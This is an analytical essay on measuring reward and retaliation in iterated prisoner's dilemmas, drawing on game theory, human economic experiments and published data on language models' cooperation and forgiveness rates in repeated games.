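Ranking these agents by gap index would put tit-for-tat well ahead, with G and V tied. Ranking them by how well two copies of the same agent do when paired with each other would put G first, tit-for-tat second and V last.

Tit-for-tat's 50% doesn't depend on the error rate being as high as 5%. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, its $q$ is $\varepsilon$ and its $1-r$ is $2\varepsilon$, so the ratio is always one half. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reported that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Tit-for-tat is still a good strategy in a short game with rare mistakes, because the decline is then slow. Two tit-for-tat players who start out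 cooperating lose half of their advantage over the 50% rate in about seven rounds at 5% error, but in about 350 rounds at 0.1% error.

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity, and G shows why it works. After a single accidental defection between two G's, the other player retaliates with probability 1/2, the first player answers that retaliation with probability 1/2, and so on. One mistake leads to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 further defection on average. The average is nine for the version of tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections, and for tit-for-tat itself the retaliation never stops. In general the sum is $r/(1-r)$. The sum is the same for V, but there it counts acts of help. One accidental act of help between two V's leads to one more on average before both return to defecting.

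Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, ecological simulations and theory to compare generosity with two other remedies for noise, contrition and win-stay-lose-shift. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation without defecting in response. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster when they had. Like win-stay-lose-shift, contrition depends on the player's own last move, so $p$ and $q$ can't fully describe it.

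Another kind of noise arises when players face several partners at once and what happens in one game affects their behaviour in another. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) concluded that this calls for even more forgiveness.

### Equal incentives, unequal shares

To turn cooperation rates into payoffs, take the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Mutual cooperation then pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. This version is convenient because average payoffs depend only on how often each side cooperates. If the agent earns $\pi$ per round and its partner earns $\pi'$, then $\pi = 3c' - c$ and $\pi' = 3c - c'$. Substituting $c = q + r\,c'$ gives

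$$\pi = (3-r)\,c' - q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi' = (3r-1)\,c' + 3q$$

The second equation is the best argument for the gap index. The partner's conduct, $c'$, affects its payoff only through $3r-1$, so the index alone determines whether the partner gains by cooperating with the agent. The partner does best by cooperating if $r$ is above 1/3 and by defecting if $r$ is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, its payoff is the same whatever it does. G and V encourage cooperation equally well, since a partner who switches from never cooperating to always cooperating gains 0.5 per round with either.

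The index omits the term $3q$, the amount a partner gets for doing nothing. G gives such a partner 1.5 per round, and V gives it 0. The following table shows the effect of this difference with several partners.

| Partner | V earns | V's partner earns | G earns | G's partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates half the time | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
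| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A copy of itself | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every row V earns exactly five times what its partner earns. For V the equations reduce to $\pi = 2.5c'$ and $\pi' = 0.5c'$, so no partner can escape this ratio, however clever it is or however much of the game it remembers. G has the same ratio measured from a different point. Its payoff falls short of 2 by five times as much as its partner's does:

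$$\text{V: } \pi = 5\pi' \qquad\qquad \text{G: } \pi - 2 = 5(\pi' - 2)$$

The gap index determines the slope of an agent's payoff line, so all other reactive agents with an index of 0.5 also have a slope of 5. The line's position depends on the agent's level of cooperation. It passes through the payoff that two copies of the agent would get when paired with each other, which is 1.8 for the rewarder and 0.2 for the retaliator.

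Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose a straight-line relation like this on both players' scores. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant, after a step in their proof. Extortionate strategies are those that secure the player a fixed multiple of the partner's surplus over mutual defection. V is extortionate, with a factor of 5. With a factor of 1, as in tit-for-tat, the two players get equal shares.

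Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, showed that all reactive strategies in the donation game are zero-determinant. The extortioners among them never forgive a defection ($q = 0$) but reciprocate cooperation often enough to make it worthwhile for the other player ($p$ between 1/3 and 1 in this game). An agent with $q = 0.01$ would behave almost identically without meeting the definition, so it makes more sense to ask how close a real agent comes than whether it qualifies.

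G belongs to the class of strategies that Stewart and Plotkin (2013) call generous in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Either both players get the full payoff from mutual cooperation, or the generous player gets less than its partner.

Later work divides strategies more broadly into partners and rivals. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a partner as a strategy that never defects first and against which the other player does best by cooperating fully. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a rival as a strategy that never lets the other player earn more than it does. G is a partner, provided that it opens with C, and V is a rival. *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), a Harvard news release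 on Christian Hilbe's work, explains that someone can exploit a partner but will earn less that way than by cooperating. In the table, for example, always-defect gets 1.5 against G but would have got 2 by cooperating.

Murase and Baek searched strategies with longer memories and found some that belong to both classes. Even so, a strategy with an index of 0.5 can belong to either class or to neither, as the rewarder and the retaliator show.

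### Winning matches and winning tournaments

When G meets V, G cooperates in two thirds of rounds and V in one third. G earns 1/3 per round and V earns 5/3. Although V outscores G in that match, playing G earns more than playing V against either opponent: 2 rather than 5/3 against a G, and 1/3 rather than 0 against a V.

Group size determines which of these comparisons matters. Suppose $M$ players all play one another, and $k$ of them use G. Each G player totals $2(k-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(M-k)$ and each V player totals $\tfrac{5}{3}k$. The difference is $\tfrac{1}{3}M - 2$ for any $k$, so G players are ahead in groups of more than six and behind in groups of fewer than six. Hilbe and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for win-stay-lose-shift, which outscores an extortioner whenever the population is larger than one plus the extortion factor, which is also six for V.

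They also simulated evolution, letting players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones drawn from all strategies that depend only on the previous round. Extortion did well only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their settings. In larger ones it helped to break up populations of defectors and then gave way to more cooperative strategies. The exception was a game between two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, because extortioners in one population never play each other. If the hosts evolved more slowly, they came to extort, the microbes adapted by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

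Stewart and Plotkin's simulations used the same donation game, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 100 players. Populations that began with extortion moved towards generosity. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near a set of robust generous strategies as chance would predict. A strategy is robust if selection doesn't favour any new strategy replacing it.

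G is too forgiving to belong to that set. Their condition lets reactive agents in a population of 100 forgive at most about 28% of defections, and G forgives 50%. Always-defect still can't take over from G under their criterion, but a newcomer that exploits G's forgiveness and cooperates with its own kind could.

Computer tournaments also show that a strategy can win many matches and still earn few points. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 5% noise. Always-defect was among the strategies that won the most matches, but those strategies had poor total payoffs. The best median payoff went to DBS, a program designed to account for noise. Most of the other leaders were strategies that the researchers had trained by machine learning. Spiteful tit-for-tat, which defects forever once its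 partner has defected twice running, also ranked high, ahead of one strategy trained specifically for noise, so forgiving everyone is evidently not the only way to cope with mistakes.

### The price of forgiveness

G loses 0.5 per round to always-defect and gives it 1.5. In general, an agent with forgiveness rate $q$ loses $q$ per round to such a partner and gives it $3q$. If a fraction $x$ of the players G meets are defectors and the rest are copies of G, G earns $2(1-x) - 0.5x$ per round and a defector earns $1.5(1-x)$, so G does better as long as defectors make up less than half of the players. An agent that forgives only 10% of defections does better than defectors until they make up about 94% of players, but it recovers from mistakes more slowly. At 5% error, it cooperates with a copy of itself in about 74% of rounds, compared with 91% for G.

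Too much forgiveness also removes a partner's reason to cooperate. Always-defect earns 3 from always-cooperate, more than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. An agent that always returns cooperation must forgive fewer than two thirds of defections for its partner to earn more by cooperating. Some retaliation is therefore needed to protect cooperation, and a safety evaluator who marked agents down for every retaliation would favour agents that anyone can exploit.

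Noise strengthens the case for retaliation in one respect. Errors shrink the gap between an agent's response to help and its response to refusal. G's index falls to the critical value of 1/3 when the error rate reaches one in six, and above that rate a selfish partner does better to defect. Tit-for-tat starts with a wider gap, so cooperating with it stays profitable up to an error rate of one in three.

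This may help to explain the tournament results that are least favourable to generosity. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments using Axelrod's points and 195 strategies from an open-source library. Each trial used a random selection of strategies and a random number of rounds, up to 200. The selected strategies played four kinds of tournament: standard, with noise, with a random ending, and with both. Each strategy was scored by its normalised rank, from 0 for first to 1 for last. Tit-for-tat's median was 0.34 in the standard tournaments, so it typically finished behind about a third of the field.

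In the 5,661 noisy tournaments with an error rate below 50%, the leaders included several harsh strategies. Spiteful tit-for-tat had a median rank of 0.063, the library's version of grim trigger 0.067 and always-defect 0.089. A strategy called Forgiver also ranked high, at 0.074. But Glynatsi and Knight drew the error rates at random from the whole range, so they averaged about 25% in these tournaments, five times the rate used above. About two thirds of the tournaments had error rates above one in six, the point at which G stops giving partners a reason to cooperate in the donation game. That threshold would be different with Axelrod's points, but it isn't surprising that defecting does well when a quarter of moves are accidents.

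A similar caveat applies to the tournaments with a random ending, where always-defect did even better, with a median rank of 0.014. Most of these games ended almost at once because the chance of stopping after each round could be anything up to 100%. When Glynatsi and Knight looked only at tournaments where that chance was below 10%, defecting strategies no longer dominated the top places. Grim trigger and spiteful tit-for-tat were still among the leaders, alongside trained strategies and programs that switch between several strategies.

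The analysis of what made strategies succeed is stronger evidence against a single reciprocity score than any of the rankings. The most important feature was how a strategy's overall cooperation rate compared with the average and median rates in its tournament. In standard tournaments, it was best to cooperate about as much as the median player, and in those with random endings, about a tenth as much. The gap index discards this overall level of cooperation.

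### Partners outside the simulation

All of these results show what would follow if an agent had G's or V's rates, but they cannot show that any real agent has those rates or would keep to them once its partner began to adapt. Tournament rankings also depend on which programs people happened to write. Ten of the top 15 strategies in Glynatsi and Knight's standard tournaments came from an earlier project that had trained them to beat the strategies in the same library.

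How partners respond is just as uncertain. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, which used Axelrod's points, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 per round to the extortioner's 3.94. But they also considered an opponent who understands that the extortioner could change its strategy. That opponent may refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of getting better terms. V's payoff then depends on whether its partner is willing to lose points over an unfair split.

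People sometimes cooperate with extortioners. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that paired human participants with computer players using extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. After a period of learning, participants cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous players, as one would expect of people who care only about their own points. They may have had little reason to resent a computer, and might be less willing to cooperate with a person who played the same way.

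## Human experiments that measure reward and punishment separately

In theory, a rewarder and a retaliator can have the same reciprocity score. This would matter little in practice if the people who reward kindness most also punished unkindness most, because one score could then represent both tendencies. Theories with a single reciprocity parameter assume something like this. Many experiments seemed to support it, since the people who contributed most to a common pot also tended to do most of the punishing.

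That pattern may be misleading, according to *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*. Someone willing to match others' contributions may give nothing because they expect the others to give nothing, and a selfish person may give a lot for fear of punishment. Contributions in such a game are therefore a poor guide to whether people return kindness. To find out whether people who reward kindness also punish unkindness, experimenters have to measure each separately, preferably in the same people.

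### A game with both options

*The Moonlighting Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) gave the second player a way to reward the first and a way to punish them. A prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to measuring the two separately, because the only unfriendly response it allows is to stop helping. The game is named after an illegal worker who can do the job or disappear with the money for materials. The employer can pay the worker or go to court, which would hurt them both.

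Two anonymous players each start with 12 talers, the experiment's currency. The first player can take up to 6 talers from the second, give up to 6, or do neither, and the experimenters triple any gift. The second player can then send money back, pay to reduce the first player's payoff by three talers for each taler spent, or do nothing. The two never meet again, so a second player who cared only about money would neither reward nor punish.

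Sixty pairs, mostly students at the University of Bonn, played the game once. Six first players neither gave nor took, and all six finished with exactly 12 talers, so none of their partners had rewarded or punished them. These pairs provide a neutral baseline, which $p$ and $q$ don't, although there are only six of them. When the first player had taken money, 10 of 11 second players punished, and those who had lost more tended to spend more on punishment (a rank correlation of 0.87). Rewarding was less uniform, as 7 of the 23 second players who received the maximum gift kept all of it.

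Abbink and colleagues concluded that retribution is much more compelling than positive reciprocity, but the counts that support this are small. If second players were equally likely to respond to a theft and to a maximum gift, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The count of 11 also excludes one second player who gave an entire balance to someone who had just taken 4 talers.

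A bigger limitation here is that each second player responded to only one move. The people who punished had lost money and those who rewarded had received some, so we can't tell whether the same person would have done both.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing theories of fairness*, solved this by having each second player commit to a response to each of the 13 possible first moves, from taking 6 to giving 6, before learning the actual one. Economists call this the strategy method, and contribution schedules in public goods experiments work the same way. 40% of second players showed both positive and negative reciprocity, 21% only positive and 15% only negative. The remaining 24% fitted neither pattern but weren't purely selfish.

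Positive and negative reciprocity went together to some extent. About 66% of the people who showed positive reciprocity also showed negative reciprocity, compared with 38% of everyone else. But nearly half of the people who reciprocated at all showed only one kind.

### What counts as neutral

Even in the moonlighting game, a response may have little to do with kindness. A second player who has gained 18 talers might send some back because they dislike unequal outcomes, whether or not the first player meant to be generous. Falk and colleagues tested this with a second version in which dice determined the first player's move. Each second player committed to a response to every possible result before an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of them.

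The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier moonlighting experiment. For example, the dice had a 7% chance of taking 6 points, a 13% chance of doing nothing and a 24% chance of giving 6. This mattered because second players might have resented a device that took points from them more often than people would. Falk and colleagues also told second players in the ordinary version how often people had chosen each move, so that both groups had the same expectations.

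Second players responded substantially less when dice chose the first player's move than when a person did, though on average they still responded. With dice, 30% of second players showed no reciprocal behaviour, whereas nobody behaved entirely selfishly when a person chose. So what looks like reward or punishment in this game is partly a reaction to the payoffs and partly a reaction to the other player's intentions.

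A "neutral" partner can therefore be one who chose to do nothing or one who had no choice. Comparing a gift with a deliberate decision to do nothing shows how much more a second player gives back after the gift, whatever the reason. Comparing a deliberate gift with the same gift determined by a dice roll shows how much of the response depends on intention. An experimenter needs both comparisons to claim that someone rewards *kindness*.

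*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) used a simpler baseline, a partner with no history. Participants recruited online chose among 11 ways of paying themselves and a partner. In dictator games, they split 10 dollars or points, so giving reduced their own share. In generosity games, their own share was fixed at 5 and they chose anything from 0 to 10 for the partner, so they could be kind or spiteful without changing what they received.

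Each kind of game had three versions. In the baseline version, participants knew nothing about the partner. In the "help" version, the partner had turned down an option that would have left the participant with nothing. In the "hurt" version, the partner had turned down an option that would have paid the participant more than any of the choices now available, such as $15 in the dictator game. The first sample (304 people) made hypothetical choices, and the second (256 people) played for small amounts of real money. The last two columns of the table show the reward and retaliation components, calculated from the average amounts given using the earlier definitions.

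| Sample and games | Baseline | After help | After hurt | Reward component | Retaliation component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, both kinds of game | 5.54 | 5.98 | 5.46 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Real money, dictator games | 3.20 | 3.74 | 3.28 | 0.54 | −0.08 |

The reward components were statistically significant and the retaliation components were not. Without the baseline, an experimenter would have seen only that people gave about half a dollar or half a point more after help than after hurt, and could have put this down to gratitude, resentment or any mixture of them. With the baseline, it is nearly all reward. (In the generosity games for real money, the three versions didn't differ significantly at all.)

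This is roughly the opposite of what Abbink and colleagues found, most likely because the unkind acts were so different. Taking 6 of someone's 12 talers is a loss, whereas participants in the "hurt" version only missed a larger gain, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may have been too weak to provoke anyone. They add that the option the partner turned down in the dictator game would have paid the participant 15 and the partner only 10, so turning it down may have seemed fair. Participants may also have wanted to appear consistent, since they made all six decisions in one sitting. The results show that the balance between rewarding and retaliating can depend on how kind and how unkind the experimenter makes the partner, not that people in general reward more than they retaliate.

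*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports a larger experiment with a reciprocity game that has no neutral move. The researchers recruited 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions, and matched some with people and others with machines. In the game, the first player either imposes a fixed pair of payoffs or lets the second player choose between two other pairs. Handing over the choice is kind if the fixed pair would have favoured the first player, and unkind if it would have favoured the second.

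Von Schenk and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight second players put on their partner's payoff because of the first move, where 0 means none and 1 means caring about nothing else. With human partners, the estimate was 0.13 after a kind move and 0.10 after an unkind one. The researchers point out that the 0.10 may include goodwill that second players would have shown to anyone, because the first move was always either kind or unkind, never neutral. So it doesn't necessarily mean that unkindness made people more generous.

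As with G and V, the interpretation depends on a neutral baseline that is missing. The difference of 0.03 between the estimates is all reward if second players would have given a neutral partner a weight of 0.10, and all retaliation if they would have given 0.13. If they would have given a neutral partner no weight, they treated even unkind partners better than neutral ones. Some participants played a dictator game, which has no first move, but each participant played only one of the two games, so nobody's response to kindness or unkindness can be compared with their own neutral behaviour.

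### Withdrawing help and paying to punish

Punishment in the moonlighting game costs the punisher money, whereas a player who retaliates in a prisoner's dilemma by defecting saves the cost of helping. A low $q$ may reflect resentment, caution or thrift. Costly punishment is harder to explain by caution or thrift, at least when people play the game only once, because the punisher gets nothing back.

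*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* measured willingness to return help and willingness to pay for punishment in the same people. In the first experiment, 184 students in Nottingham entered how much they would contribute for each amount the others might give. Of these students, 49% counted as conditional cooperators, and the 27% who always entered zero counted as free riders. The analysis left out everyone else. The students then played a single public goods game in new groups of four, with 20 tokens each.

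In groups that had no way to punish, conditional cooperators gave 7.39 tokens on average and free riders gave 1.85, so the schedules did predict who would help. In the other groups, players could see what each member had given and then pay to punish. Each unit spent took two from the target. Free riders in these groups gave nearly as much as conditional cooperators, presumably to avoid punishment. Surprisingly, they also spent an average of 1.38 units punishing people who had given less than they had, compared with 1.14 for conditional cooperators, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

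A second experiment, with 272 students, examined motives for punishing. After everyone had contributed, a random draw decided whether each unit a player spent on punishment would remove three units from the target or only one. When it removed three, conditional cooperators and free riders both spent an average of 1.19 units. When it removed one, conditional cooperators spent 0.56 and free riders 0.68. One-to-one punishment doesn't change the difference between the punisher's and the target's payoffs, so a wish to catch up with the person who gave less can't explain this spending. Free riders and conditional cooperators also reported similar levels of anger at low contributors.

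A moderate difference between the two groups could have gone undetected despite their similar averages. The three-to-one condition had 77 conditional cooperators and 35 free riders, and their spending varied so much that the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.6 units either way, about half the average spending. But free riders spent as much or more in all three comparisons, so there is no sign of the shortfall that a single reciprocity parameter predicts. The first experiment did find one difference. The more the rest of the group gave, the more likely conditional cooperators were to punish a low contributor, and the less likely free riders were to do so.

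This is a worse problem for a single score than a mirror pair. A free rider's schedule is flat, so a gap index or slope calculated from it would be zero, marking the person as not reciprocal. Yet the same person will pay to punish someone for giving too little. No formula applied to the schedule can detect this, because the schedule includes no opportunity to punish.

Field evidence also suggests that refusing help and paying to punish are separate responses. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (Redhead, Gervais and colleagues, 2024) reports on 496 people in four rural communities in Colombia. Each participant saw photographs of the other adults in the community and played three games. In the first they could keep some coins or give them to particular neighbours, in the second they could take a coin from anyone, and in the third they could pay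 to reduce a neighbour's earnings by four times what they paid. They also marked the neighbours they considered especially generous or selfish.

Participants never learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them, so their choices were not responses to moves in the games. Redhead and colleagues treat the choices as a reflection of existing relationships. Their model estimates whether two people tend to treat each other alike, after allowing for how often each gives, takes or punishes in general. The first three columns of estimates in the table show this tendency for each game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last two show how seeing a neighbour as selfish related to giving to that neighbour and to punishing them.

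| Community | Participants | Mutual giving | Mutual taking | Mutual punishment | Seen as selfish: giving | Seen as selfish: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 186 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| Lowland | 154 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.40 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| Altiplano | 111 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| Highland | 45 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.01 | −0.42 | 0.16 |

In the altiplano community, people were much more likely to punish neighbours they thought selfish but hardly less likely to give to them, so a record of gifts alone would have shown almost no reaction to selfishness. The highland community seems to show the reverse, but it was small and punishment was very rare, so both of its punishment estimates are consistent with anything from a moderate negative to a moderate positive relation.

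The relationship between generosity and punishment varied by community. In the lowland community, people who gave more to others also paid more to punish, as the single-parameter theories predict. In the other three they didn't, and on the coast and the altiplano the punishers tended to be people who took a lot and gave little. Redhead and colleagues suggest that poorer people there may punish richer neighbours to reduce inequality, while punishers in the lowland community may be enforcing a norm. They didn't test this explanation, and the study is correlational.

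Research on children hints that the two tendencies may also depend on different abilities. Schug, Takagishi and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, had pairs of Japanese preschoolers divide scented erasers. One child proposed a split of two erasers, and the other could accept it or reject it, which left both with none. The second child then divided two more erasers however they liked. Children who understood that another person can hold a false belief were more likely to share after a fair offer, but this understanding was unrelated to rejecting unfair ones. The finding about rejection is weak evidence because the study had only 52 responders, not all of whom received an unfair offer, and a child who was offered nothing lost nothing by rejecting the offer.

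### From people to AI agents

In people, the tendencies to reward kindness and to punish unkindness can vary separately, and they do so often enough to matter. An evaluator therefore can't justify giving an AI agent a single reciprocity score by claiming that the two always rise together. They do in some samples, such as the lowland community, but finding that out required measuring both.

We can't predict from the human results which pattern a particular AI agent will show. The balance between reward and retaliation changed with the size of the injury and differed between communities, so there is no single human rate to apply to an agent. Punishment in the Nottingham experiments was correlated with anger, but an AI agent might punish for some other reason or not at all. Training on human writing could give an agent human patterns of reciprocity, but later training could change them, and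 only testing the agent itself would show which pattern it has.

Experiments in which people play against machines measure how people treat machines, so they don't fill this gap. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, reciprocity toward a machine depended on who received its earnings. When participants knew that a person would get the money, they responded to the machine's moves much as they did to a human partner's. When nobody would get it, or when participants had no information about who would, both reciprocity estimates fell to about zero or slightly below. A company could use these results to help predict how customers will treat its purchasing agent, but they are of little use for predicting how the agent will treat the customers.

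The designs of these experiments apply to AI agents better than their numerical results do. An evaluator can give an agent a partner who does nothing, a partner who moves according to a dice roll, and an option to pay to punish. One difficulty Zhao and colleagues raised is that a person who answers the baseline, help and hurt versions in one sitting may try to be consistent. This is easier to avoid with an AI agent, because the evaluator can start a new session for each version, with no record of the others.

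## Language models in repeated games, read with both rates

Affonso gives $p$, $q$ and the gap index for each of 25 language models from seven developers. Comparing all three numbers shows that some models with similar scores behave differently.

### How Affonso measured the rates

The models played 38 games, but the response rates come only from the cooperation games: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games and three other social dilemmas. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, labeled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, and listed every earlier round. It also stated the total number of rounds, usually ten.

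Affonso used two designs. In Design F, 16 models, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves, and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and always-defect. Each pairing played each game five times. In Design G, nine frontier models played only the fixed programs, once each. The two groups therefore faced different partners, and the rates for the frontier models come from far fewer games. The table below gives the results for 12 of the 25 models.

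| Model | Design | $p$ | $q$ | Gap index | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | G | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.883 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | F | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.833 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | G | 88.7% | 8.8% | 0.799 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | G | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.747 | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | G | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.707 | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | F | 62.9% | 5.6% | 0.573 | 38.5% |
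| GPT-4o Mini | F | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.489 | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | F | 54.8% | 8.8% | 0.460 | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | F | 35.0% | 5.9% | 0.291 | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | F | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.279 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | F | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.077 | 6.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | F | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.079 | 19.9% |

### Similar scores, different behaviour

The indices of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 Nano differ by only 0.012, well within the sampling error of about 0.045 either way. Yet R1 cooperates more often after both cooperation and defection, and it forgives defections at nearly four times Nano's rate. At these rates, if a partner cooperated half the time, R1 would cooperate in 37% of rounds and Nano in 20%. The difference in the actual games was larger, 36.6% against 15.1%, partly because partners had cooperated before 53% of R1's responses but only 32% of Nano's.

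Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also have similar index values, 0.799 and 0.833. They differ most in forgiveness. Sonnet 4.5 forgave 8.8% of defections, and Gemini 3 Flash forgave 0.3%. Some of this difference may come from their partners, since Sonnet 4.5 played only against fixed programs. But when the index is this high, a few percentage points of forgiveness can greatly change how much two copies of a model cooperate with each other.

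By the self-play formula, $q/(1-r)$, two reactive agents with Sonnet 4.5's rates would cooperate in about 44% of rounds in the long run, compared with about 32% for R1's rates, 8% for Nano's and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash's. These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, because the models may not be reactive and their games were short. If both agents opened with C, two with Sonnet 4.5's rates would cooperate in about 69% of their moves over ten rounds, and two with Gemini 3 Flash's in about 51%. The opening matters less for R1 and Nano because their index is lower. Depending on how they opened, two agents with R1's rates would cooperate in 27% to 41% of moves, and two with Nano's in 7% to 21%.

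Sonnet 4.5 has no observed self-play results because Design G didn't include self-play. Affonso plots the self-play results for the Design F models but doesn't list the numbers. In the plot, most models cooperated at least about as often with copies of themselves as with other models. That pattern is too general to confirm or refute the figures for R1 and Nano, but someone could check them against the public round-by-round data.

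The gap index can also be misleading when a developer replaces a model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini has a higher index than the older GPT-4o Mini (0.573 compared with 0.489), but it cooperated less often after both cooperation and defection. The index rose because cooperation after defection fell by 12.7 points, while cooperation after cooperation fell by only 4.3 points. An evaluator who tracked only the index would correctly report that the newer model was more responsive, but would miss that its overall cooperation had fallen from 50.3% to 38.5%. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, has a much lower index than its V3 but cooperated more.

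These cases are exceptions in Affonso's data. Across all 25 models, the gap index has a correlation of about 0.91 with the overall cooperation rate, whereas Molnar and colleagues found a correlation of zero across all possible reactive strategies. The correlations differ because none of the 25 models forgave more than about 24% of defections, so the index depends mostly on $p$. Every model also has $p+q$ below 1, which puts them all on the same side of tit-for-tat as V, the vengeful agent, so no two of them form a mirror pair, which would need a model on each side. The index is therefore a fair guide to how cooperative these models were in these games, but only because they were all unforgiving, which an evaluator can't know without measuring $q$.

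### Labels and sampling error

Affonso also sorts the models into six types by setting thresholds for $p$ and $q$. The types preserve more information than one score, but they are less clearly separated than their names make them sound. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% of the time after defection. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% of the time after defection.

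GPT-4.1, with rates of 72.2% and 1.5%, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso labels it a strict reciprocator. Affonso counts five of the six Anthropic models as strict reciprocators in the main text but all six in the supplementary table.

The definition of a grudge-holder is doubtful. Affonso likens strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat has a $q$ of 0, so it is a grudge-holder by this definition. The two strategies differ in whether they resume cooperation once the partner does, and those responses count towards $p$, so a low $q$ can't show that a model holds grudges.

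Small samples add to the uncertainty. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.6, classified as a strict reciprocator, forgave 8 of 179 defections, and that Gemini 3 Pro, classified as a grudge-holder, forgave 5 of 181. One more forgiven defection would have made Gemini 3 Pro a strict reciprocator. The 95% Wilson intervals, 2.3% to 8.6% and 1.2% to 6.3%, overlap substantially, and both include the 3% threshold that separates the two labels. If the models were equally forgiving, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

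Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every response as independent. Opus 4.6's 179 responses to defection came from at most 72 games, and one game against always-defect supplies nine of them. But the difference in forgiveness between Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Sonnet 4.5's interval runs from 5.8% to 13.2%, while Gemini 3 Flash's is entirely below 1%.

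The known ending also affects the rates. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso's rates include that round. If partners cooperated as often just before the last round as they did in general, leaving out round 10 would raise Gemini 3 Pro's $p$ from 77.5% to about 87% and its $q$ from 2.8% to about 3.1%, just over the threshold. Part of this model's apparent weak reciprocity is therefore ordinary end-of-game defection.

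### Asking models what they would do

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the outcome of the previous round to the model and asked for its next move, instead of waiting for each situation to arise in a game. They asked 50 times for the opening move and 50 times for the move after each of the four possible outcomes. They called the options L and R, used Axelrod's payoffs, and specified the game's length only as several rounds.

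The table shows how often each model cooperated. Its last three columns, which are not in the study, average over the model's own last move, giving cooperation and defection equal weight.

| Model | Opening | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | $p$ | $q$ | Gap index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
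| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 51% | 21% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 77% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 99% | 41% | 0.58 |

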